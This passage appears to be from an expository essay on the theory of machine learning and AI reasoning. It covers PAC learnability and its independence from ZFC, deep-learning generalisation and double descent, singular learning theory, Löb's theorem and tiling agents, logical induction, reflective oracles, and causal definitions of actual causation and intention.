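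For yes-or-no classification, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the dimension. PAC learning gives the vague terms "learnable" and "enough data" definitions that support theorems. Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues (2017), in *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms*, call the VC dimension result remarkable because it reduces a question about arbitrary probability distributions and arbitrarily complex learners to a question about finite sets of points.

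### A learning problem that the axioms don't settle

Ben-David and colleagues asked whether a similar dimension exists for learning in general. *Learnability can be undecidable*, the version of their work published in 2019, illustrates the problem they studied with a website that has to choose an advertisement. Each advertisement targets a certain set of people, and the goal is to choose the one whose targets visit the site most often, using only a sample of past visitors.

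Suppose every visitor has a whole number, and the site may target any finite set of numbers. A good method is to target every number from 0 up to the largest seen so far. After *m* visitors, the next one falls outside this set only if her number exceeds all the earlier ones. Each of the *m* + 1 visitors is equally likely to have the largest number, so the probability of a miss is at most 1/(*m* + 1), or 1 per cent after 99 visitors. The method works because a single example, the largest, is enough to reconstruct a finite set that covers the whole sample.

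If visitors instead correspond to real numbers between 0 and 1, this method fails because infinitely many reals lie below any maximum. A successful method would have to keep a few examples and use them to reconstruct a finite set containing the rest. The infinite sizes in order are ℵ₀, the size of the set of whole numbers, then ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on. Ben-David and colleagues prove that keeping at most *k* examples is enough if and only if the number of points is smaller than ℵ_*k*. The class is therefore learnable exactly when the set of real numbers is smaller than ℵ_ω, the first size above all of these. The standard axioms of set theory, ZFC, neither prove nor refute this, so no dimension like Vapnik and Chervonenkis's can characterise learnability in general.

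The authors concede that this case may never arise in practice. The note *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis* (2019) argues that the problem isn't really undecidable, since no algorithm solves it. The definition of learning is exact but too broad, because a "learner" in the proof is any mathematical function from samples to sets, including functions that no computer could calculate.

*From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) proves, by reduction from the halting problem, that no program can determine for every describable class whether it is learnable, even in ordinary yes-or-no classification. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (2026) shows that even for a class of VC dimension 2, the standard axioms of set theory may not settle whether a certain kind of learner exists. These results have not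 hindered engineers, who work with particular classes. Their difficulties with the theory arose with neural networks.

### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image-recognition networks twice, once on the correct labels and once on random labels, which have no pattern linking them to the images. They used images from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten categories, and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million in 1,000 categories. The results below are for networks trained without regularisation (measures that keep a network simple, such as a penalty on large parameters).

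| Data | Labels | Correct on training images | Correct on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly and then did no better than guessing on new images. Training took only slightly longer than on the true labels, with the same settings. Networks also fitted images made of pure noise. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, but did steadily worse on new images as the share of random labels grew.

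This makes the classical bounds useless here. The CIFAR-10 network has 1,649,402 parameters. If a computer stores each in 32 bits, the class contains 2 to the power of 53 million networks, and the PAC bound for 5 per cent error requires about 730 million images. The network was trained on 50,000. VC dimension doesn't help, because a class that can fit any labelling of the training set has a VC dimension far too large to give a useful bound. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network needs only 2*n* + *d* parameters to fit any labelling of *n* points described by *d* numbers each. For their CIFAR-10 images, that is about 102,000 parameters, a sixteenth of the number in the network they trained.

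The PAC theorem still holds, but the experiment refutes the explanation people had drawn from it, that networks generalise because they can only express simple rules. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that if the class were effectively simple, the networks would have failed to fit the random labels in training. Since the same network generalises from one set of labels and not from the other, no quantity that ignores the labels can explain the difference. This rules out the number of parameters and the VC dimension, as well as the usual measure of how much a training method's output depends on any single example, since that measure is the same for all labellings.

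Regularisation raised accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images from about 86 to 89 per cent, but the networks generalise without it, so it isn't why they generalise either.

One version of the old theory works better. We fix a code for networks in advance and replace ln|H|, which depends on the number of networks in the class, with the description length of the trained network (times ln 2). The bound then depends on the labels. Random labels for 50,000 images contain about 166,000 bits of information, so any network that reproduces them needs a description of at least about that length, and the bound correctly gives no guarantee. A network that has learned a real pattern may have a much shorter description. However, to guarantee even the 11 per cent error that the best CIFAR-10 networks achieved, we would have to describe one of them in about 7,900 bits, roughly a kilobyte. More refined bounds of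 this type are tighter, but they usually remain well above the measured error.

Another suggestion is that the training procedure tends to produce simple solutions. Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, a measure of error on the training data. In linear models, if many settings fit the data perfectly, gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest parameters overall. Zhang and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on this explanation. In one of their tests on handwritten digits, changing how they prepared the images halved the error on new digits, even though the overall size of the parameters rose from about 220 to 390.

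### Double descent

As a model gets more parameters, its error on new cases often falls, then rises until the model has just enough parameters to fit the training data exactly, and then falls again. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent in 2019. Statistics textbooks used to teach only the first fall and the rise, which they explained by the model starting to fit noise.

An exact calculation is possible for linear regression. Suppose 100 noisy measurements each depend on *p* independent, normally distributed features, and we choose the best fit, or the smallest perfect fit if there are many. The expected error on new cases due to noise, as a multiple of the noise variance, is *p*/(99 − *p*) when *p* is below 99 and 100/(*p* − 101) when it is above 101:

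| Number of features | 50 | 90 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error due to noise | 1.0 | 10 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

With 100 features, there is exactly one perfect fit, and it has to bend sharply to pass through every noisy point. With 1,000, there are infinitely many, and the smallest spreads the noise thinly over many features. A model with too many features can also miss part of the real pattern, so the second descent doesn't always end below the first. But the calculation shows why counting parameters is misleading. The error depends on which perfect fit the procedure selects, and a theory that bounds the error of the worst rule in the class doesn't account for this.

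### Learning mechanics

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a theory of the training process is emerging, and cites five lines of work in support. Simon and colleagues call the theory learning mechanics and model it on physics. It aims to predict average behaviour accurately, whereas PAC theory gives worst-case guarantees, and it describes aggregate quantities such as the loss rather than individual parameters. They are optimistic partly because nothing about training is hidden. Researchers can record every parameter at every step and repeat any experiment, so they say the obstacle is complexity.

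Researchers can solve the training of some simplified networks exactly. In a deep linear network, each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results, so the whole network computes a linear function, but its parameters interact as they do in real networks. Under certain starting conditions, it learns the strongest patterns in the data first, and a pattern twice as strong takes roughly half as long to learn. A network that learns the properties of living things would separate plants from animals before robins from canaries. Another solvable model treats the network's output as a linear function of its parameters, which lets researchers predict its error on new data. Double descent also appears in this model.

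Another line of research studies what happens as the number of neurons per layer, the width, goes to infinity, much as physicists derive the ideal gas law by letting the number of particles go to infinity. The result depends on how fast the starting parameters shrink as the width grows. If those of the last layer shrink as 1/√width, the theory predicts "lazy" training, in which the network's output changes as it learns, but the change in its internal activity roughly halves each time the width quadruples. If they shrink as 1/width, training is "rich", and the network develops new internal features. The difference also appears in small networks. In an experiment with 200 neurons, multiplying the output by 0.1 made the neurons line up with the patterns in the data, while multiplying it by 30 left them almost where they started, though the loss still fell.

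This work led to the most useful result so far, which concerns hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose before training. The most important is the learning rate, which determines the size of each training step. In ordinary networks the best learning rate falls as width increases, so engineers would have to search for it again at each size, which is too expensive for the largest models. The theory of rich training implies a way of scaling the settings with width, called μP, that keeps the best learning rate nearly constant. Engineers can therefore find it on a small network and use it on a large one. In 2022 Greg Yang and colleagues used this method to find settings on a network with 40 million parameters that worked well on one with 6.7 billion. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the proof concerns infinite width and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at the widths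 people use.

A fourth line of research looks for simple empirical laws, as Kepler and Boyle did. The best known are the scaling laws, which relate a network's loss on new data to its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used in training. Each relation is a power law. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss of language models was proportional to *N*^(−0.076), where *N* is the number of parameters, as long as data and computing power were not limiting. Ten times as many parameters would then reduce the loss by 16 per cent, and halving it would take about 9,000 times as many. Researchers have since added to the formula a floor below which the loss can't fall. According to Nguyen, scaling laws and infinite-width theory are the few frameworks in deep learning that extrapolate far beyond the data behind them. But nobody can yet derive the exponent,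 so engineers measure it on small models and have to measure it again if they change the data or the design.

Researchers can explain the number in another of these laws, which concerns sharpness, or how steeply the loss curves in its most curved direction. When gradient descent uses the whole data set at each step with learning rate η, sharpness typically rises during training until it reaches about 2/η and then stays there. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature *c*, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − η*c*, so the distance grows if *c* is greater than 2/η. If η is 0.02, this threshold is 100. When *c* is 90, the factor is −0.8, so the parameters jump from side to side but settle at the bottom. When *c* is 110, the factor is −1.2, and each jump is bigger than the last. In real networks, the growing jumps push the parameters towards flatter regions, which brings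 the sharpness back down. It is still unclear why sharpness rises in the first place.

The last line of evidence is that different networks often end up alike. Image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random input, and the internal representations of language models resemble those of vision models more closely as the models improve. If this similarity is real, a theory of one network should apply to many. This evidence is the weakest of the five as a basis for a theory, because the degree of similarity depends on which measure researchers use, and Simon and colleagues list that choice as an open problem.

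### Singular learning theory

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed a different approach, singular learning theory, which replaces the number of parameters with the learning coefficient, λ. This coefficient measures how quickly the set of good parameter settings shrinks as we require a loss closer to the minimum. For small ε, the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum have a volume proportional to ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor.

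If a model has one parameter *w* and its loss is *w*², the settings with loss below 0.0001 form an interval of length 0.02, and λ is 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, the interval is ten times as long, and λ is 1/4. The loss is flatter near its minimum, so we need fewer digits to specify a good setting. For ordinary statistical models, λ is half the number of parameters. In neural networks it is usually smaller, because many parameters are redundant. For example, if a network multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, and the correct output equals the input, any pair with *ab* = 1 is perfect. The two parameters count as one, so λ is 1/2 instead of 1.

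Watanabe's theorems concern a Bayesian learner, which assigns probabilities to all parameter settings and updates them with each example. If some setting describes the data source perfectly, this learner's expected error on new data (in a suitable measure) is about λ/*n* after *n* examples. The theory also predicts sudden changes in which settings the learner favours. It favours the region of settings with the smallest value of *nL* + λ ln *n*, where *L* is the lowest loss in that region. Suppose one region has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 5, and another has a loss of 0.05 and λ = 20. After 1,000 examples the values are about 135 and 188, so the learner favours the first region, which is simpler. After 10,000 they are about 1,046 and 684, and the learner has switched to the second, more accurate region.

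Some researchers who study the insides of networks hope to explain training as a sequence of such switches. Simon and colleagues see them as pursuing the same goal with different tools. The difficulty is that gradient descent isn't a Bayesian learner, and it can stay in a region that a Bayesian learner would have left. Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network either, but researchers can estimate it by sampling settings near the trained one. That makes λ more measurable than description length, but less measurable than temperature.

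### Frontier models and changed data

Sceptics point out that researchers have been looking for a theory of neural networks for decades. Simon and colleagues reply that the systems worth explaining are recent, that many more people now work on them, and that other sciences took decades too. This is a fair answer to the claim that no theory is possible, though it gives no positive reason to expect one.

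A more specific objection is that solvable networks are primitive compared with frontier large language models. The authors agree that a full theory of such models is a long way off, but they expect partial theories to be useful before then, as μP already is, though such examples are few so far. Most of the theory explains regularities that experimenters had already found, and engineers could have discovered rules for the learning rate by trial and error. The theory is also most developed for training on a fixed data set, whereas developers now train frontier models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model's actions determine what data it sees next. The authors list extending the theory to reinforcement learning among their open problems.

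A scaling law predicts a language model's average loss over a huge body of text. Even a perfect one would leave out most of what people want to know about the model, because two models with the same loss could differ in whether they can prove a theorem or follow an instruction. Simon and colleagues respond by dividing the work among three fields. Learning mechanics is the physics of deep learning, the study of mechanisms inside trained networks is its biology, and the study of models' abilities and goals is its psychology. The plan is reasonable, but chemistry links biology to physics, and nothing similar links these fields yet. Simon and colleagues themselves ask how to define a "feature" of a network, the basic unit of the biology.

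The harder problem is data that changes after training. Suppose the junk-mail filter mislabels every fake invoice and nothing else, and fake invoices make up 4 per cent of the mail. Its error is 4 per cent, within the PAC guarantee. If fraudsters notice and fake invoices rise to 40 per cent of the mail, the error rises to 40 per cent too, and the theorem no longer applies. Nguyen observes that there isn't even a robust general definition of when an input is too different from the training data. Changes too small for a person to see can also make an image classifier confidently wrong.

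Learning mechanics has no direct answer to this. The paper comes closest in replying to critics who say that the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of networks, where it argues that the field needs both. No learning method can generalise from completely arbitrary data, so networks must succeed by exploiting some structure that images, sound and text share. A theory of that structure might predict which changes a network will survive, but the paper can only list candidates for it, such as the regular decline in word frequency from common words to rare ones.

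## Can logic formalise reasoning, including reasoning about oneself?

Some founders of AI planned machines whose knowledge and reasoning people could inspect, unlike those of a trained network. Such a machine would store its knowledge as sentences of formal logic and reason by deducing new sentences from them. McCarthy proposed such a program, the Advice Taker, in 1959, and he and Hayes developed the idea in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). Their program stores sentences about its goal, the current situation and the effects of actions. It searches for a strategy that it can prove will achieve the goal, then carries it out.

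Logic defines deduction exactly. A conclusion follows from premises if it is true in every case where all the premises are true, and a proof is a list of steps that a simple program can check. A machine's sentences may therefore be enough to solve a problem even if the machine can't find the solution. To study only whether the sentences are enough, McCarthy and Hayes imagined a "Missouri program", with the motto "Show me", that finds no proofs itself. A person supplies a proof that some action will achieve the goal, and the program checks the steps and, if they are valid, takes the action.

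### The frame problem

Suppose a man wants to talk to a friend, so he looks up her number and dials it. He has a telephone and a telephone book, and his friend is at home and listed in the book. If he looks up a listed number, he will know it, and if he dials the number of someone at home, they will talk. McCarthy and Hayes wrote these premises in logic and found that they don't imply that the two will talk, because they don't rule out the friend leaving home, or the telephone disappearing, while he looks up the number.

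They had to add that looking up a number doesn't change where people are or what the man owns. With *n* actions and *m* facts that can change, a program might need *m* × *n* such statements. A household robot with 100 actions and 1,000 changeable facts could need 100,000 of them, nearly all to specify that an action leaves a fact unchanged. This is the frame problem. McCarthy later defined it in *The Frame Problem Today* (1987) as the problem of describing the effects of actions without listing everything that stays the same.

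An obvious remedy is a rule that facts normally stay as they are. Ordinary logic can't express this easily, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion, whereas a conclusion about what normally happens must be withdrawn when an exception turns up. Logicians developed systems that allow this, but in 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed how they can go wrong. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at Fred. If we assume as few unexplained changes as possible, two stories fit equally well. Either the gun stays loaded and Fred dies, or it becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred lives. Each story contains one exception to the rule, so the rule gives no reason to prefer the sensible one, in which Fred dies.

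In 1991 Raymond Reiter found a solution for simple cases that uses one statement for each fact that can change. For example, the friend is at home after an action if and only if the action brings her home, or she was already there and the action doesn't take her away. The robot then needs 1,000 statements instead of 100,000. However, the method works only if someone lists every action that can change each fact, and everyday life has no such list. McCarthy and Hayes saw this difficulty too. The page with the phone number may be missing, the caller may be blind, or the telephone system may be out of order, and we can always think of another exception.

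### Knowing every consequence

A program that plans a telephone call also has to reason about what people know. McCarthy and Hayes treated a person as knowing the combination of a safe if his idea of it equals the actual combination. This is exact, but it counts a lucky guess as knowledge. They also found that a basic step of logic, replacing one name with another for the same thing, can fail in sentences with "knows" or "wonders". George IV wondered whether Walter Scott was the author of the Waverley novels. Scott was the author, but replacing "the author of the Waverley novels" with "Scott" gives the false statement that the king wondered whether Scott was Scott.

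Epistemic logic, which the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka founded in 1962, deals with both problems by defining knowledge in terms of possible worlds. A person knows *p* if *p* is true in every world compatible with her information, and the actual world is always one of these. Suppose Ann draws a red, green or blue card and sees only that it isn't blue. Two worlds remain, one where the card is red and one where it is green. She knows that it is red or green, since this holds in both worlds, but she doesn't know that it is red.

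Under this definition, a person knows every consequence of everything they know. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, and no real person has it. If Ann knows *p*, then *p* is true in every world she can't rule out. If *q* follows from *p*, then *q* is also true in all those worlds, so Ann knows *q*. For example, if she knows the rules of chess, she also knows whether White can force a win, which nobody has yet worked out.

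Probability theory has the same problem, as *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it is true in every possible case, so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as any statement it follows from, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything. Expected-utility theory inherits this assumption, so it cannot represent someone changing their mind by thinking.

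One could easily weaken the definition so that a person knows only the sentences on their own list, whatever they are. This fits everybody, but almost nothing follows from it, so it does badly on Carnap's requirement of fruitfulness. Other proposals apply the laws of probability to an implication only once the reasoner has proved it. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that these leave open what probabilities to assign before the proof, which is when a reasoner needs them.

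### Löb's theorem

Logic has been more successful in establishing what proofs can show about proofs. Let T be a consistent system of axioms that a program can list, with enough arithmetic to describe T's own proofs. Peano arithmetic is an example. We write T ⊢ P for "there is a proof of P in T", and □P for the sentence of arithmetic that expresses this. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that:

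if T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P.

In words, if T proves the statement "if P is provable in T, then P is true", then T proves P. Löb's theorem therefore implies that T can prove this statement only for sentences P that it also proves. This is surprising because the statement seems to express only confidence in T, and one would expect it to hold for every P.

The proof uses Gödel's method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves to obtain a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then P", or □L → P. Assume that T ⊢ □P → P.

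1. Any proof of L would also yield a proof of □L → P. Since T can check proofs, it would yield a proof of □L as well, and the two together prove P. T can carry out this argument itself, so T ⊢ □L → □P.
2. With the assumption, this gives T ⊢ □L → P.
3. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T ⊢ L.
4. Since L now has a proof, T ⊢ □L. With step 2, T ⊢ P.

If P is the sentence 0 = 1, then □P → P amounts to "T doesn't prove 0 = 1". A consistent T can't prove 0 = 1, so it can't prove □P → P either. This is Gödel's result that such a system can't prove its own consistency.

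### Trusting a successor

Suppose an agent controls the gates of a dam and takes an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action is safe. It considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. It can't check all the successor's future actions one by one, so it looks for a general argument:

1. The successor will take an action *b* only if T proves that *b* is safe.
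2. If T proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe.
3. Therefore, every action the successor takes will be safe.

The agent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's program. Step 2 has the form □P → P, where P is "*b* is safe", and the agent must prove this in T for every *b*. By Löb's theorem, T proves step 2 for an action only if T already proves that the action is safe. If T proved step 2 for every action, T would also prove that opening every gate during a flood is safe. So the agent can approve only actions it could have approved without the successor.

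Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* uses "tiling" for an agent that produces agents like itself, and calls the failure of trust the Löbian obstacle. An agent can avoid the obstacle once by adopting a stronger system, T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true, which lets it approve a successor that uses T alone. But that successor can approve only a successor with a still weaker system, so a series of ten designs would have to start with several such assumptions and drop one at each step.

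The obstacle arises only if the agent demands proof. Mathematicians rely on colleagues who use the same axioms because those axioms have worked so far, which is good evidence but not proof. An agent could also verify how a particular successor will behave on a particular task, much as engineers verify some programs today. The theorem rules out a general proof, within the agent's own system, that the system is reliable, but an agent that acts on strong evidence doesn't need one.

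### The five-and-ten problem

Löb's theorem also causes trouble for an agent that reasons about its own next action. In their work on embedded agency, Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent knows its own program and knows that it will receive whichever bill it takes. It searches all proofs in T up to some large length for a statement of the form "if I take the five, I get *x*, and if I take the ten, I get *y*". If it finds one with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

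This program takes the five, even though it looks sensible. Let P be the statement "if I take the five, I get $5, and if I take the ten, I get nothing".

1. Suppose that T proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the five, because 5 is greater than 0.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It doesn't take the ten, so the second half of P has a false "if" part, which makes it true in ordinary logic.
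4. So if T proves P, then P is true. This argument uses only the agent's program and the rules, so T can carry it out, and T ⊢ □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem (in a version for proofs of limited length), T proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Every step is valid, and T has proved nothing false. "If I take the ten, I get nothing" is true in the logician's sense because the agent doesn't take the ten. But a person making the choice wants to know what she would get if she did take it.

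One repair is to add a rule that if the agent finds a proof that it won't take a bill, it takes that bill at once. T already proves that taking the ten yields $10, so a proof that taking it yields nothing would give a proof that the agent doesn't take it. The new rule would then make the agent take it, and T would have proved something false. As long as T proves only truths, the misleading proof can't exist, and the agent takes the ten. The repair is clever but unsatisfying, because it works by making the agent's choice unprovable in advance and leaves undefined what would happen if the agent chose differently.

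### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replaced the all-knowing reasoner with one that improves over time. Each day, the reasoner assigns every sentence a probability, which is also the price of a share in that sentence. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner must buy and sell at its own prices. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction adds newly proved theorems to a list.

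A trader is a rule for placing orders. It may use all the prices so far, but the amounts it buys and sells must vary continuously with them. It must also be efficiently computable, meaning that the time it needs to compute its strategy for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. A plausible net worth of a trader is the value its cash and shares would have under some assignment of true and false that the theorems proved so far haven't ruled out. The trader exploits the market if its plausible net worths over all days have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader exploits.

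For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents and the proof appears on day 10. A trader who buys one share a day never has more than $5 at risk and gains 50 cents a day forever after the proof appears, so the market isn't a logical inductor. A trader can also profit without any share ever paying out. Suppose "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 together. Once deduction yields "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 together.

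The requirement weakens the old condition that nobody should be able to make a sure profit from a person's bets. It covers only bets that a program could find in reasonable time, whereas the old condition covers every possible set of bets, including ones that only a logically omniscient bettor could find.

Distant digits of π illustrate this. Take the Ackermann function, whose value for *n* = 4 already has more digits than the observable universe has atoms, and let the *n*th sentence be "the digit of π at the *n*th of these positions is a 7". These sentences are easy to write down but infeasible to check. Suppose one in ten of them is true, but the price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* kept returning to 15 cents. A trader who sold a share each time would gain 5 cents per share on average, and by limiting its stakes it could exploit the market. So the prices must approach 10 cents, provided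 that no efficient method can pick out positions where a 7 is more likely than elsewhere. The 10 cents is only an interim probability, because each sentence's price goes to $0 or $1 once deduction has had time to settle whether the sentence is true.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet the criterion. Their program combines more and more of the efficient traders into one large trader, with a limited budget for each, and every day looks for prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because trades vary continuously with prices. If a trader buys a share at 40 cents and sells it at 60, there is a price in between at which it does neither. They also derive many properties that earlier writers had put forward separately as marks of good reasoning, among them the following:

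- Every price settles down in the long run, and the final prices obey the laws of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence that deduction can refute.
- If an efficient program can write out a series of theorems, the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches 1, even if its proof won't appear until long afterwards.
- If exactly one of several sentences must be true, such as "this program outputs 0", "it outputs 1" and "it outputs 2", their prices come to add up to about 1 before anyone can run the program.
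- The market comes to price statements about its own current prices accurately. A sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day *n* is below 80 cents gets a price closer and closer to 80 cents, so that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on.
- For any computable function *f*, the probability on day *n* that the axioms lead to no contradiction within *f*(*n*) symbols approaches 1. The probability that they never lead to one stays below 1.

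The last result gives a partial answer to Löb's theorem. The market can't prove that its axioms are consistent, but it comes to rely on them for proofs of any specified length. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a short account of the same work, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) add that logical inductors place strong trust in their own reasoning. This trust is closer than proof to how mathematicians rely on arithmetic, but it concerns a reasoner's confidence in its own later probabilities. The dam controller needed to know more than that about its successor.

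The main thing missing is a useful limit on how long all this takes. For the junk-mail filter, learning theory could guarantee an error below 5 per cent after about 370 messages. Logical induction has no comparable figure, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that in one important respect it can't have one. Suppose a program could calculate, for any provable sentence and any price below a dollar, a deadline after which the sentence's price would stay above that level. The price of an unprovable sentence ends up below a dollar, so it would eventually miss one of these deadlines. We could then find out whether any given sentence is provable by searching for a proof and a missed deadline at the same time, since one search would always succeed. No program can decide provability in general, so no program can calculate these deadlines.

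Changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor, so a market could price "1 + 1 = 2" at zero for its first billion days and still meet the criterion. No finite record of a system's answers can therefore show whether it meets the criterion. The known algorithm is far too slow to use, and it doesn't choose which questions to think about. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The criterion is an exact and very fruitful explication, but it doesn't help measure how well an actual machine reasons.

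### Reflective oracles

Reasoning about oneself becomes harder when others are reasoning too. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If each player is a program that runs the other's program to predict its move, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on, so neither finishes.

In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a way out called a reflective oracle. An oracle, in computer science, is an imaginary device that a program can consult. This one takes questions of the form "does this program, given this input, produce this output with probability above *p*?", even about programs that consult the oracle themselves. It answers yes if the probability is higher than *p* and no if it is lower. If the probability is exactly *p*, it may answer at random. (For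 programs that may run forever, it answers as if the missing probability were shared out among the possible outputs.)

The random answers prevent the contradiction that ruled out a program for the halting problem. A program could ask the oracle whether its own probability of outputting "heads" is above one half, then output "tails" if the answer is yes and "heads" if it is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs "heads" with probability exactly one half, and at that probability the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

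*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses such oracles to address a problem that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. Players who update their beliefs by the rules of probability learn to predict one another if each assigns positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains a player's best responses when the player is uncertain which strategies in the class the others are using. The strategies that a program with a reflective oracle can compute form such a class, and they include every ordinary computable strategy. A 2016 paper had claimed this result, but Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote that paper, found that its statement and proof weren't quite correct.

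They show that when players with suitable beliefs of this kind repeat a known game forever, they come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. If the players don't know the game either, each can instead pick a hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and act on it for a time. The probability that a player's strategy is within any chosen margin of the best response then approaches 1.

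A program can produce a series of guesses that converges on the answers of one particular reflective oracle, though nobody can tell at any stage how close the guesses are. The players must all consult the same oracle. More than one oracle can satisfy the definition, and choosing one fixes in advance a consistent set of expectations the players have of one another, which real players would have to work out for themselves.

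## Can causal models define intention, deception and harm?

The agent in the five-and-ten problem couldn't evaluate "if I take the ten" properly once it could prove that it would take the five. Causal models give such sentences a definite meaning. A causal model describes a situation with one equation per variable, and "if X were different" means replacing the equation for X and leaving the others unchanged.

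*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives the standard definition of a structural causal model. The model has a set of observable variables and a graph, without loops, whose arrows run from causes to effects. Each observable variable has an independent noise variable, which stands for whatever the model leaves out, and a function that determines the variable's value from its direct causes and its noise.

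Suppose air pressure is low on 20 per cent of days, a barometer needle falls exactly when pressure is low, and a storm comes on 90 per cent of low-pressure days and on no others. Someone who sees a fallen needle should expect a storm with probability P(storm | needle = fallen) = 0.9. Pushing the needle down with a finger is an intervention. It replaces the needle's equation with "needle = fallen" but leaves the pressure unchanged, so the probability of a storm is still P(storm | do(needle = fallen)) = 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

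We can also calculate what would have happened on a particular day if one equation had been different, keeping that day's noise the same. The definitions of intention, deception and harm all use such counterfactuals.

### Actual causation

Philosophers use the term "actual causation" for causation between particular events, as in "the lightning caused the fire", to distinguish it from general claims such as "smoking causes cancer". Lawyers test for it with the but-for test, which asks whether the effect would have happened without the supposed cause. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, considers a forest where lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned it down. The forest would still have burned if either had been absent, so by the but-for test neither caused the fire.

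In 2001 Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed applying the test under hypothetical changes to other variables. If the arsonist hadn't dropped the match, the fire would have depended on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the match. They also required that the cause still produce the effect under the hypothetical change. Hopkins and Pearl showed in 2003 that this definition still counted too many things as causes. Suppose a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C loads and shoots his own. If B had shot and C hadn't, the death would have depended on A, so the definition makes A's loading a cause of death even though nobody fired that gun.

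The 2005 version requires the effect to follow even if we make only some of the hypothetical changes. If we change only C's action, neither B nor C shoots and the prisoner lives, so A is no longer a cause. In another counterexample, a bodyguard puts an antidote in coffee that nobody has poisoned. The definition still makes the antidote a cause of the drinker's survival, because it would have mattered if there had been poison. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) concluded that causation must involve more than equations, and added a theory of what normally happens.

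The 2015 version is simpler. It doesn't allow hypothetical values for the other variables, but lets us hold them at the values they actually had. X = x (where X may be several variables) is an actual cause of φ if:

- X = x and φ both happened;
- there are a value x′ and a set W of other variables, with actual values w, such that [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, meaning that φ would not have happened if X had been x′ and W had stayed at w;
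- no smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

A's loading no longer counts as a cause. Neither does the antidote alone, though the antidote and the absence of poison together do. In the forest example, the lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is part of it. Halpern says he knows no convincing way to argue that any definition of causation is the right one, and that one can argue only that a definition is useful. Carnap also judged explications by their usefulness.

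### Intention

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, distinguish intending an effect from only foreseeing it, using causal models where some variables are an agent's decisions and others are its utilities. An agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make that action at least as good as the one it chose.

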